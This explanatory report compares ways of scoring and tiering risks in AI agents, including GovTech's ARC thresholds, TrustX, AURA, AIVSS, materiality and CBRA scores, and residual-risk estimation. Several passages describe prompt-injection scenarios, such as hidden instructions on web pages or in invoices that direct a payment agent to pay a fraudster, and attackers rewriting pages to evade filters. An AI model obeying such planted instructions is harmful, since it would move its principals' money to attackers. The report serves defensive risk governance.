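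Small changes in scoring can also matter more than the choice of rule. If the assessors had scored the impact of every Researcher risk one point lower, the company would still treat 8 risks under the moderate rule. Under the aggressive rule, it would treat none instead of the original 8, because no risk would reach an impact of 4. The aggressive rule's result therefore depends on the assessors having been right to score each of those 8 risks 4 rather than 3.

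### Why the scores fall into two groups

In both examples, every risk with an impact of 4 or 5 also has a likelihood of 4 or 5, so neither agent has a rare but severe risk. GovTech's rules would give different results for that kind of risk.

This is probably partly because of what the agents do. Neither can make payments, and Fact Checker has no permission to change files, so the worst outcomes are mostly bad information and its consequences. Both also read the web, which raises the likelihood and impact of an attack together. Some scores are low because safeguards are already in place, such as the markers that separate a user's text from Researcher's instructions.

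The assessors may also have let likelihood influence their impact scores. Khoo and colleagues give a weak model an impact of 4 partly because it means a "higher likelihood of poor reasoning". They similarly justify the impact score for unchecked tool inputs by the higher likelihood that an attack reaches the model. These are reasons for a high likelihood score. An assessor who reasons like this will rarely record a severe event as unlikely, so a rule designed to catch such events will rarely apply.

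For these two agents, the intended audience affects the list of relevant risks more than the threshold does. Researcher's list includes undesirable content, unqualified advice and controversial content, with impacts of 4, 4 and 3. For Fact Checker, the same three risks have impacts of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because it is an internal tool, and none of them needs treatment. These differences in context account for three risks on Researcher's list, while moving from the conservative to the aggressive rule removes one.

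*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes this dependence on context further. It argues that the same failure mode can justify very different controls in two deployments, so it offers possible controls for each failure without prescribing any. An organisation might accept a higher failure rate and use fewer controls where the possible harm is minor. GovTech's register gives teams firmer instructions, but only for risks that pass the threshold, so the scores have to account for context.

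### A risk that came back

One of the risks that Fact Checker's threshold screened out is error propagation, in which one agent makes a mistake and later agents build on it. GovTech Singapore gives it an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2, because the system has some redundancy and its agents can cross-check one another. The product is 6, so the team adopts no controls specifically for it.

After choosing controls for the other risks, the team lists three main residual risks: sophisticated prompt injection, difficulty in telling good sources from bad, and "cascading hallucination", in which false information from an early step spreads through later ones and biases the verdict. The team now considers cascading hallucination particularly likely for novel or complex claims, and warns that cross-checking may miss false reasoning that is internally consistent. It plans to collect user feedback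 and compare it with the system's internal reasoning.

This is very close to the risk the team had already set aside. GovTech's team did treat invented facts, where a cascade would start, and it caught what was left in its final review. But the review has no standard template, and another team might not have thought of the problem again. A threshold of 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood would have kept error propagation on the list from the start, along with three other risks: a model trained on poisoned or biased data, instructions that don't separate the system's rules from the user's request, and false facts in the knowledge base.

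Khoo and colleagues score the same failure at 4 for both impact and likelihood in Researcher, because none of its agents has to check what earlier agents produced. The scores needn't agree, since the two systems differ in design, but Fact Checker's lower likelihood score depends on cross-checking that its developers later describe as unreliable. An assessor who accounted for that weakness might have scored likelihood at 3. The moderate rule would then have included the risk, but the team's own rule would still have excluded it, because that rule requires a product above 9 and this one would be exactly 9.

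### Errors in the published counts

The figures in the main text of Khoo and colleagues' paper do not match those in its appendices. The text lists 10 relevant risks for Researcher, but only three of them are among the nine in the appendix. Two others, RISK-053 and RISK-054, are not in the register, which ends at RISK-046. The text also lists RISK-036 and RISK-038, which concern computer use and unfamiliar interfaces, but Researcher has neither capability.

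The totals are also inconsistent. The text gives 48 applicable risks for Vibe Coder, the hypothetical agent that builds web apps, but the whole register contains only 46, and GovTech Singapore's website also gives 46. Counting the entries for each agent's components, design and capabilities gives 37 applicable risks for Vibe Coder, where the text gives 48, and 28 for Researcher, where the text gives 38.

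The text most likely refers to an older register with 28 baseline risks, ten more than the current 18. This would account for the ten extra risks in Researcher's total and for the text listing RISK-034, 035, 036 and 038 where the appendix has RISK-024, 025, 026 and 028. It would also fit the paper's description of Vibe Coder as having double Researcher's number of capability risks, since subtracting 28 from the two published totals leaves 20 and 10.

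In a smaller error, the appendix scores RISK-018 (missing records of the agent's decisions) twice and leaves out RISK-014 (agents that reinforce one another's mistakes in a runaway loop). Scoring RISK-014 could add one to any of the recalculated totals for Researcher.

None of this undermines the method, and the recalculated results differ from the published one by a single risk. But an organisation that used the example as a template could look for controls for things its agent cannot do. The conference version by Khoo and colleagues repeats the numbers but omits the appendices, so its readers are less likely to notice the problem.

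### What the lower threshold does for Vibe Coder

Khoo and colleagues report 25 relevant risks for Vibe Coder and 10 for Researcher. They say this is because more risks apply to Vibe Coder and because its company is more conservative, setting a threshold of 3 for both scores. They do not publish Vibe Coder's full scores, so readers cannot work out how much of the difference comes from each cause.

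The published totals imply that at least 5 of Vibe Coder's additional relevant risks come from entries it shares with Researcher. Vibe Coder has all of Researcher's capabilities and four more: tool use, code execution, file and data management, and system management. All 38 of Researcher's risks should therefore apply to it, which leaves 10 from the extra capabilities. Even if all 10 were relevant, 15 of the shared risks would also have to be relevant, compared with 10 for Researcher.

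Either the lower threshold or higher scores could explain those 5. Scores could be higher because a baseline risk such as excessive permissions is more dangerous in an agent that can run code and change server settings. Lowering Researcher's likelihood threshold from 4 to 3 adds nothing to its list, but this is weak evidence about Vibe Coder, whose scores may be distributed differently.

The deletion of files or database tables, the only Vibe Coder risk with published scores, doesn't show how much moving the threshold changes either. Its impact of 3 and likelihood of 4 meet both companies' thresholds. If its likelihood had been scored 3, which would also have been defensible, it would need controls under Vibe Coder's threshold but not under Researcher's.

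Using different thresholds for the two agents also makes their totals hard to compare. If a dangerous agent gets a lower threshold as well as higher scores, its list grows for both reasons. A lower threshold may be sensible caution for a single agent, but Khoo and colleagues want governance teams to build up a view of risk across the whole organisation. To do that, a team would need to count every agent's risks under the same rule, even if it applies stricter rules to some agents when choosing controls.

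### An agent for which the threshold matters

The earlier example was an agent that pays a firm's suppliers and holds credentials for its bank account. Its assessors might produce the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive | Product above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker steals the credentials and empties the account | 5 | 1 | Treat | No | Treat | No |
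| A fraudster redirects a large supplier's payments for months | 4 | 2 | Treat | No | No | No |
| The agent exposes every supplier's bank details | 4 | 1 | Treat | No | No | No |
| Hidden text in an invoice triggers a series of false payments | 3 | 3 | Treat | Treat | No | No |
| The agent pays a month's invoices twice | 3 | 3 | Treat | Treat | No | No |
| A fault delays all payments for a week | 3 | 2 | No | No | No | No |
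| The agent misreads figures and overpays by small amounts | 2 | 5 | No | No | No | Treat |
| The agent records payments under the wrong budget | 2 | 2 | No | No | No | No |
| **Risks treated** | | | **5** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

The conservative firm treats five risks, the moderate firm two and the aggressive firm one. The aggressive firm treats the stolen credentials, which the moderate firm does not. A firm that multiplies the scores also treats one risk, but it picks the small overpayments instead of the stolen credentials. Under Researcher's published threshold, the firm would treat none of the risks.

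These differences would affect how the firm builds the agent. One control in Khoo and colleagues' register lets an agent only propose payments, while a separate program carries them out. The firm could keep the bank credentials in that program, so an attacker who took over the agent could not steal them. A firm that has already screened out the theft has less reason to consider this design, and switching to it after launch would cost more.

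Only one risk in this case, the stolen credentials, has a higher impact than any of Researcher's. The rules disagree so much mainly because the scores lie closer to the rules' thresholds than Researcher's do. This will often be true of agents with access to money, personal data or critical systems, because severe outcomes are possible but existing safeguards may make many of them unlikely.

### Choosing a threshold

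In *Implementing the ARC Framework*, GovTech Singapore has the central governance team set the threshold and then test it on two or three pilot systems: a simple one, a complex one and one with a new kind of use. The team adjusts the threshold if it misses critical risks or flags too many trivial ones. GovTech says an organisation that wants a quick start can skip adapting the framework to its circumstances, including its risk tolerance. The organisation would still have to choose a threshold, and GovTech offers its three rules only as illustrations.

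Pilots will help only if the agents tested have risks near the threshold. A governance team that tested the conservative, moderate and aggressive rules on Researcher would get 9, 9 and 8 relevant risks. It could easily conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters and then apply the same rule to a payment agent. At least one pilot should test an agent that can do something expensive or irreversible.

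In the assessment tool that *ARCvisor* describes, a language model proposes the scores, and the user reviews and edits them, then sets the thresholds. This order is convenient and lets the user see the effect of each choice, but a development team with a deadline has an obvious reason to choose the threshold that gives it the least work. The governance team can prevent this by fixing the threshold rule before anyone sees the scores and requiring a written reason for any later change.

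The scores are still useful for checking a rule. Once the team has its list, it can apply the neighbouring rules and review the risks that are added or dropped. For Researcher, GovTech's three rules differ on one risk, controversial content. For the payment agent, they differ on five, including the stolen credentials, and somebody with authority over the firm's money should decide what to do about each.

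## How do other methods place a whole agent in a risk tier?

The GovTech framework gives a team a list of risks for each agent. An organisation with hundreds of agents also has to decide which ones to examine first, which need a senior manager's approval and which can go ahead with basic checks. To help it decide, it can give each agent a risk tier, a single class such as low, medium or high.

Most tiering methods score similar properties: what the agent can do, how far it acts alone and how much damage it could cause. They combine the scores differently, so they can place the same agent in very different tiers. Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers, and a clerk starts approving every payment. One method would leave the agent in the highest tier, while another would move it from the middle tier to the lowest.

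### The TrustX classification

Liu and colleagues at the Responsible AI Institute published the TrustX classification in July 2026. An assessor using it scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Decision scope | One task | One department or function | The whole enterprise |
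| Temporal coupling (how risk builds up over time) | Isolated actions | Chains of actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Has full authority to execute transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other organisations' systems, or several domains |
| Blast radius (how far harm spreads) | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public |
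| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or effects that cascade |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or harmless data | Internal or confidential data | Regulated data or the firm's most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk (harm from accumulated data) | None | Limited | Builds up across sessions or through inference |
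| Data egress paths (ways for data to leave) | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes |

The assessor also chooses one of the five autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues defined. Three rules then determine the tier:

- **Low:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy level 3 or 4 also moves a borderline agent from low to medium.
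- **High:** any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.

Liu and colleagues call this a "critical dimension" approach, meant to keep an average from hiding a serious risk. A system of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it.

Each tier has its own controls. Low-risk agents need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Medium-risk agents need measures such as an off-switch and closer monitoring. High-risk agents need third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may also need approval from the company's board before deployment.

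The assessor also completes a checklist of extra risk factors, including personal data, financial transactions and lending decisions. These affect which controls the tool recommends but not the tier.

### Seven example agents

Liu and colleagues scored a typical agent of each of seven types.

| Agent | Autonomy level | Average score | Dimensions scored 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 2.33 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | High |
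| Tool-using agent | 3 | 2.08 | System reach, data egress paths | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 5 | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | High |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | High |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 1.25 | None | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 1.17 | None | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | 1 | 1.17 | None | Medium |

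The decision-support system shows what the critical dimension rule is for. It only advises the person who makes the decision, and eight of its twelve scores are 1. But some systems of this type read medical or financial records, so it scores 3 for data sensitivity. The rule makes it high risk because of that single 3, which its average score of 1.42 would have hidden.

### Testing the TrustX rules

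The average never changes an agent's tier, although Liu and colleagues keep it because they think it separates low-risk agents from medium-risk ones. An agent is low risk only if every score is 1. An agent with no 3s reaches an average of 1.5 only if at least half its scores are 2, and a single 2 is enough to make it medium risk.

The autonomy level adds little either. An agent at level 3 or 4 doesn't need approval for every step, so it should score at least 2 for autonomy. Level 5 could make a difference, because an assessor might score autonomy as 2 on the grounds that the user still has an emergency off-switch. In every other case, an agent's tier is its highest score.

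This makes the tiers very uneven. There are 531,441 ways to score twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. One gives a low tier, 4,095 give a medium tier, and the other 99% give a high tier. Real agents are not spread evenly across these combinations, but none of the seven examples is low risk and four are high risk.

One of the examples also contradicts the rubric. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, such as payments and purchasing. Yet they give this type a 1 for action authority, which means it only reads or advises. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. With a 3, the average would rise only from 1.25 to 1.42, but the agent would move from medium to high risk. A company that copied the published profile for a payment agent would skip the third-party validation that the rubric requires.

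The error also shows a weakness of using the highest score. One wrong score among twelve barely changes an average, but it can change the tier under this rule. An organisation using the rule should have a second person check the scores, especially when the highest is a 2.

Liu and colleagues list four ways to deploy a coding assistant and give the tier they expect for each, so that users can check their choices. They expect autocomplete, which only suggests code, to be low risk. But their own example comes out as medium risk, because it scores 2 for persistence (it remembers the session) and 2 for data sensitivity (it may see confidential source code). To be low risk, it would need to have no memory and work only on code that is public or not sensitive, which would rule out most companies' use of it.

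### Is the highest-score rule too strict?

Liu and colleagues discuss the objection that their rule could discourage useful products. They give the example of ambient voice technology, software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features, and Liu and colleagues credit it with large gains in efficiency.

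They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that developers who learn about a serious risk early can add safeguards that help the product last. They also expect AI legislation to become more binding, and think that products built without considering governance will not survive it.

The argument against offsetting is convincing, because an agent's inability to make payments does not reduce the harm to patients whose records it leaks. But the reply does not address what happens when most agents fall into the top tier. A board that has to approve dozens of high-risk agents will have little time for each, and the tier will not help it decide which ones deserve the most attention.

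The rule also gives developers little credit for partial improvements. The tool-using agent scores 3 for both system reach and data egress paths. If its developers blocked the external routes for data to leave, the agent would be safer but still high risk. A company could address both problems by ranking agents within the top tier by their number of 3s. The autonomous and physical agents have four 3s each, the tool-using agent has two and decision support has one. This ranking would be crude because the dimensions do not matter equally, but a board could use it as a starting point.

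### Averaging

An average has the opposite weakness. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, average the risk of each action an agent takes, such as a single payment. A team can do this before deployment, or the agent can assess its own actions while it runs. A language model proposes a score between 0 and 1 for each dimension, such as privacy or fairness, and people can review the scores. If the risk depends on the context, for example on whether a supplier is new, the dimension takes a weighted average across the contexts. The overall result is the normalised gamma score:

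gamma = 100 × Σ (dimension's weight × dimension's score) ÷ Σ (dimensions' weights)

In the sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically. One that scores from 30 to just under 60 needs safeguards, and a person must decide on any that scores 60 or more.

Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as one possible split, giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to those specific to the field and 10% to those specific to the action. Suppose the payment agent is about to pay a large invoice into a bank account that the supplier supposedly changed yesterday. The universal and field-specific dimensions all score 0.2, but the danger specific to this action, that the new account belongs to a fraudster, scores the maximum of 1:

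gamma = 100 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 28

The payment would go ahead without review. With this split, a danger specific to one action can add at most 10 points to the score.

AURA has a second measure for such cases, the weighted variance, which shows how unevenly the risk is distributed. Here the variance is 0.0576 and its square root is 0.24. Satta Chiris and Mishra multiply the square root by 200 to get a concentration coefficient, here 48 out of 100. When gamma is low but the variance is high, they recommend a review of the outliers. But the sample thresholds approve everything below 30 whatever its variance, so a team that automated them as written would skip that review. The team could instead send any action with one very high score to a person, which would bring back a version of the TrustX rule.

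OWASP has a scoring system for security flaws in agents, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It rates one flaw in an agent, and not the agent as a whole. In its commonly described form, the assessor starts with the flaw's score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that runs from 0 to 10. The assessor then gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten features that can make a flaw in an agent more dangerous, such as the ability to change its own code, and adds them up. The final score combines the two results:

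AIVSS = (CVSS score + total for agent features) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The multiplier is optional and reflects how easily attackers can exploit the flaw in practice.

OWASP describes an attack on an agent with an outdated library for reading PDF files. The attacker uploads a specially made PDF and can then run code on the agent's system. The payment agent could have this flaw too, since suppliers often send invoices as PDFs. If the flaw scores 9 under CVSS, the agent's features total 6 and the multiplier is 1, the overall score is 7.5. The same flaw in a simple document reader, with features totalling 2, would score 5.5.

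The payment agent correctly scores higher than the document reader, but both scores are below the original 9, even though the features are supposed to account for added danger. With this formula and a multiplier of 1, the AIVSS score is lower than the CVSS score whenever the features total less than the CVSS score. A security team that put AIVSS and ordinary CVSS scores in one queue could therefore fix its agents too late. The system is still changing, and Huang (2026) announced a new version in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Published scores should include the version number, because the formula may differ between versions.

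### Combining impact, autonomy and tools

*Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a materiality score for banks' agents, calculated using both multiplication and addition. Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10. An agent scores 5 if it makes recommendations to a person with authority to act on them, and 10 if it can write directly to a trading or credit system without confirmation. Autonomy (A) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.

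The tool score (T) adds up a weight for every tool the agent has. Tools that only read internal data count 0.5 each, and tools that read external sources count 1. Tools that can write count 2.5 if their effects are reversible and 5 if they are not. The total cannot exceed 20. The full formula is:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The maximum score is 38. Tier 1 is the highest tier here, unlike in the TrustX classification, and starts at 28.5. Tier 2 starts at 15.2, and any lower score is tier 3.

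Suppose the payment agent has an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 4, because people see only the exceptions. It reads invoices and the supplier list, drafts payments and makes transfers, so its tools score 0.5 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 8.5. Its materiality score is 0.6 × 32 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 22.6, which puts it in tier 2.

If a clerk approves every payment, autonomy falls to 1 and the score to 8.2, so the agent drops to tier 3. That score is lower than the 9.2 Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj give an agent that only indexes documents and logs but has 60 tools for reading them. Every agent whose actions all need approval is in tier 3, because even with the maximum impact and tool scores it would reach only 14.

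This gives the approval step a lot of weight. Agents in tier 1 must pass tests for manipulation through their inputs, while those in tier 3 need only checks on the distribution of their outputs. A bank following these rules would not have to test whether a malicious invoice could mislead the payment agent, because it would rely on the clerk to notice a bad payment, even after hundreds of approvals a day.

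The TrustX classification would give the opposite result. The approval step would reduce the agent's autonomy score to 1, but its authority to make transactions would still score 3 and keep it in the high tier, even though the firm had added a useful control. Neither result seems right when a clerk checks the agent's payments carefully but not perfectly.

The materiality score also lets extra tools raise an agent's tier, although Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj say they prove that the number of tools alone can never do so. Their proof shows only that the tool term adds at most 8 points, which is too few to reach tier 2 by itself. An agent with an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 3 gets 9 points from those scores and belongs in tier 3. If it also has 40 tools that only read internal data, its score rises to 17 and it moves to tier 2.

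The tool term also matters in their own simulated bank, where 7 of the 17 agents would drop one tier without it. This may be reasonable if those agents have tools that can do serious damage, but it means the tool weights need as much scrutiny as the impact scores.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj keep an agent's tier separate from whether it may run at a given moment. When an agent fails a test, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly, without changing any tiers. In the simulation, the failure of the agent that directs trades blocked six others, including a tier 3 agent that only formats reports.

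This protects agents that depend on a riskier one, but a minor agent can also supply data to an important one. If a simple data-retrieval agent gave a trading agent wrong prices, the bank could lose money quickly, yet the retrieval agent's low tier would have required only light testing. The simulation does not cover this case because none of its tier 1 agents depends on another agent. A bank could address this risk by giving each agent at least the tier of the most important agent that relies on it.

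### Multiplying

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, multiplies four factors in its Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA). According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), the assessor starts by asking for the worst that could happen if the system made a mistake or somebody misused it. The formula is:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permissions × impact

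Criticality is what would break if the service failed or turned hostile. Impact is the largest plausible harm from one incident. The Cloud Security Alliance scores a low-risk content helper at 1 and an agent that can change access policies in a live system at 48.

The score places a system in a low, medium or high tier, which determines how much of the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix a company should apply. The matrix has about 240 control objectives in 18 areas. High-risk systems need almost all the relevant objectives, while the controls for medium-risk systems focus on validation, monitoring and transparency.

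If each factor is scored from 1 to 4, the payment agent might score 2 for criticality, 3 for autonomy, 4 for permissions and 2 for impact. The product is 48, the same as for the agent that can change access policies. The product does not show whether the two agents are dangerous for the same reasons, so the firm would need to keep the four separate scores to choose controls.

The Alliance presents multiplication as an advantage because a small reduction in autonomy or permissions can lower the score substantially. This rewards teams for adding controls, which the TrustX rule often does not. But a firm can also get a much lower score by changing the easiest factor to change, even if the worst possible outcome stays the same.

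### Four rules applied to one agent

The payment agent's four invented scores also allow a direct comparison of the rules. Each row of this table changes one thing about the agent or the scoring, except the fourth, which combines two changes.

| Version of the payment agent | Scores | Maximum | Average | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3, 4, 2 | 4 | 2.75 | 11 | 48 |
| A clerk approves every payment | 2, 1, 4, 2 | 4 | 2.25 | 9 | 16 |
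| The agent can pay only known suppliers | 2, 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 9 | 24 |
| Both restrictions | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 7 | 8 |
| Original, with a fifth dimension that scores 1 | 2, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 2.40 | 12 | 48 |

The maximum stays at 4 when the clerk starts approving payments, because the agent still has the same permissions, but the product falls by two-thirds. The average and the sum fall by the same amount for either restriction, so neither gives the firm a reason to prefer one restriction to the other.

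The clerk's approval gives a better product than the limit on suppliers, 16 against 24, but only because of how the levels are numbered. The approval lowers a score from 3 to 1, which divides the product by three, while the limit lowers one from 4 to 2, which divides it by two. If the firm numbered the same levels from 0 to 3, the approval would reduce the product to zero, as if the agent had become harmless. The maximum would still show permissions as the worst problem.

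In the last row, the agent is unchanged, but the assessor has added a dimension on which it has a low risk score, such as memory. The average falls and the sum rises, while the maximum and product stay the same. A team could therefore lower its average by adding harmless dimensions, and a team that used a sum would have to reset its cut-offs whenever it added a dimension.

The maximum is the safest of the four rules for deciding which agents need a specialist's attention, because lower scores cannot hide a serious risk and an unnecessary review usually does less harm than a missed danger. It is a poor guide to progress, however. To judge progress, the firm should compare the individual scores before and after a change, since all four rules discard some of that information.

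### Should a more sophisticated model raise the tier?

*Super Intelligence* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US regulator of national banks, gives the agency's examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI and agents. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, following an executive order from the autumn of 2026. The term does not mean that the systems are more intelligent than people.

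The OCC allows a bank to classify a system by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The invented payment and letter-drafting agents differ in the same way.

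The OCC's supervisory framework includes illustrative risk tiers. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists factors a bank could consider, including reversibility, financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions. These overlap heavily with the TrustX dimensions. The list also includes explainability and how much systems depend on one another.

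Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework is a resource for examiners and creates no enforceable standards, and that the regulator does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bad automated loan, for example, is still a credit risk. Examiners may still ask about the framework's factors, so banks have a good reason to check their own tiers against them.

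None of the twelve TrustX dimensions directly measures the model's ability, and neither do the factors in the materiality score or CBRA. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing a payment agent with a drafting assistant, but a firm could mistake the tier for a complete measure of risk. A payment agent that misreads one invoice in 50 would get the same tier as one that misreads one in 10,000, although the first is far more likely to cost the firm money. The tier, like GovTech's capability list, would also stay the same if the firm switched to a much stronger model.

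These tiers mostly measure how much harm an agent could do, and a firm needs test results to judge how likely that harm is. The firm could use those results to score reliability as a thirteenth TrustX dimension. Under the highest-score rule, the reliability score could raise an agent's tier but never lower it, so even a very accurate payment agent would stay in the high tier.

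## How is the risk left after controls estimated, and who accepts it?

A risk tier shows how much harm an agent could do and the register shows which controls it needs, but neither shows how much risk remains once those controls are working. GovTech Singapore requires teams using its framework to judge this residual risk, but provides no template because, it says, the answer depends so heavily on the use case. It suggests asking where harm could still occur despite the controls and what the controls' limitations are. Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after several controls, and call identifying it "intrinsically difficult".

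Fact Checker's developers chose a response to each of their three residual risks, such as monitoring the system's outputs for signs of prompt injection and starting with small pilots in which experts check its verdicts. They did not score the risks again after adding controls, so a reader cannot tell how much, if at all, the controls lowered the risk from malicious websites, which was initially scored 20 out of 25.

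### Controls hidden in the first score

Comparing scores before and after controls works only if the first score excludes the controls that the second one counts. In the Researcher example, the first score already includes some controls. Khoo and colleagues give the risk of a compromised model an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 1 because the agent "uses verified LLMs from trusted providers". Using only such models is also the first control listed for this risk in the register, which classes it as a cardinal control. But a likelihood of 1 keeps the risk below the relevance threshold, so the team no longer has to adopt the control that made the likelihood low.

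This makes no difference when the agent goes live, but a year later an engineer who wants to save money could switch to a model from an unknown developer without violating any control on the agent's list. The low score also removes a second cardinal control, a binding agreement that the model's supplier will not log the company's data or train on it. A trusted supplier might still do both, so the reason for the low score does not justify dropping this control.

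Two other Researcher scores have the same problem. Khoo and colleagues consider it unlikely that a user's text will interfere with the agent's instructions because markers separate the two. Those markers are the register's cardinal control for that risk. They also consider malicious tools unlikely because the agent uses trustworthy search tools, and the register requires tool servers to come from trusted developers.

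Assessors could avoid this by scoring every risk as if the organisation had no protection, but that would be artificial because no company runs an agent without passwords. Most risks would also get high scores. Letting the first score include existing safeguards would be more practical, provided the team writes down each one it relied on and treats it as a required control. The team must then avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If a web filter has already lowered the first likelihood score from 4 to 2, it cannot also justify lowering the residual score from 2 to 1.

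### What a second filter adds

Estimating the number of successful attacks shows more clearly what each control contributes. Suppose a purchasing agent compares suppliers online and can pay deposits of up to £100. Each month it opens 10,000 pages containing hidden instructions to pay a fraudster. Without controls, 20% of these attacks would succeed, or 2,000 a month. A filter that stops 90% of those would reduce the number to 200.

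The firm then buys another filter, which also stops 90% of the attacks when tested alone. The number that still succeed is:

successful attacks = pages × success rate without filters × share the first filter misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the filters' failures are independent, an attack that gets past the first has the usual 10% chance of getting past the second, so the result is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 20. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the last factor is 1 and the result is still 200.

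Each filter misses 200 of the 2,000 attacks when tested separately, but those tests cannot show how many attacks get past both. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 200. To find out, the firm has to run the second filter on the 200 attacks that got past the first.

Filters from two suppliers are likely to miss some of the same attacks, because the suppliers may train them on the same published attacks or build them on similar models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public competition to attack agents, found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of its 41 scenarios and against several families of models. A second filter built on another company's model may therefore share some of the first one's weaknesses.

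The 90% figure describes the attacks that the firm used in its test, but attackers who learn what the filters block will also try something else. If they rewrite half of the pages to pass both filters, those 5,000 pages produce 1,000 successful attacks. The other 5,000 produce 10 if the filters fail independently, for a total of 1,010, about 50 times the original estimate of 20.

GovTech's five-point likelihood scale would give both 20 and 2,000 successful attacks a month a score of 5. A firm using that scale would therefore see no benefit from two filters that together stopped 99% of attacks. It should record its estimate of the number of attacks alongside the score.

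### Following a failure along its path

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much controls reduce risk. An assessor first traces the path of a failure through up to seven layers of a system: physical equipment, sensors, data, computation, actions, the outside environment and timing. At each layer, the assessor records how it fails, for example through corruption or delay. For the purchasing agent, a path could run from a malicious page (data) to a bad decision (computation) to a payment (action).

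The assessor then calculates a score for that path:

residual risk = F × R × E × S × A ÷ K

F is the frequency of the threat, R is how reachable the system is, and E is how easily someone could exploit it. S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how far the harm spreads along the way. K is the effectiveness of the controls, which Karim and colleagues define as a ratio:

K = chance of catastrophe without the controls ÷ chance of catastrophe with them

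For a single hostile page, the purchasing agent's first filter cuts the chance of a successful attack from 20% to 2%, so K is 10. Adding the second filter raises K to 100 if the filters fail independently, but leaves it at 10 if they miss the same attacks. Karim and colleagues allow assessors to multiply the effects of separate controls as an approximation, but warn them to model overlapping controls together.

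The two probabilities come from a Markov model, in which a system moves between states and the chance of each move depends only on its current state. The states are safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. Each move has a rate, such as how quickly the system detects a compromise. Better controls change the rates so that fewer failures reach the catastrophic state, which the system cannot leave.

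Karim and colleagues apply the method to a warehouse robot and to a bank's agent that processes loan documents. The chances without controls in this table follow from their other figures.

| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the path | Corrupted sensor reading | Corrupted loan record or prompt |
| End of the path | Collision or unsafe movement | Misused workflow and poor audit records |
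| Chance of catastrophe without controls | 77% | 30% |
| Chance of catastrophe with controls | 51% | 22% |
| K | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Residual risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |

These chances apply once a failure has begun, and they cover only the next 0.75 seconds. That is a sensible period for a robot that has to stop before it hits someone, but it is very short for a loan application. Karim and colleagues describe it as a narrow slice of the bank's operations.

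The inputs to the scores are default values that experts assigned, so the scores are less precise than they look. Karim and colleagues say that readers should use them only for comparison, not as estimates of losses. Even the comparison depends mostly on the assumed values for severity and spread. The robot's score is 2.65 times the banking agent's, and those two values alone would make it 2.64 times as high. The other factors almost cancel out. K comes from a model rather than a direct guess, but the model's rates are expert judgements until somebody measures them.

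K also depends on the period chosen. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each day without controls and a 0.1% chance with them. Over one day, K is 10. Over a year, the chances rise to 97% and 31%, so K falls to about 3, even though the controls work as well as before. Two teams can compare their values of K only if they use the same period.

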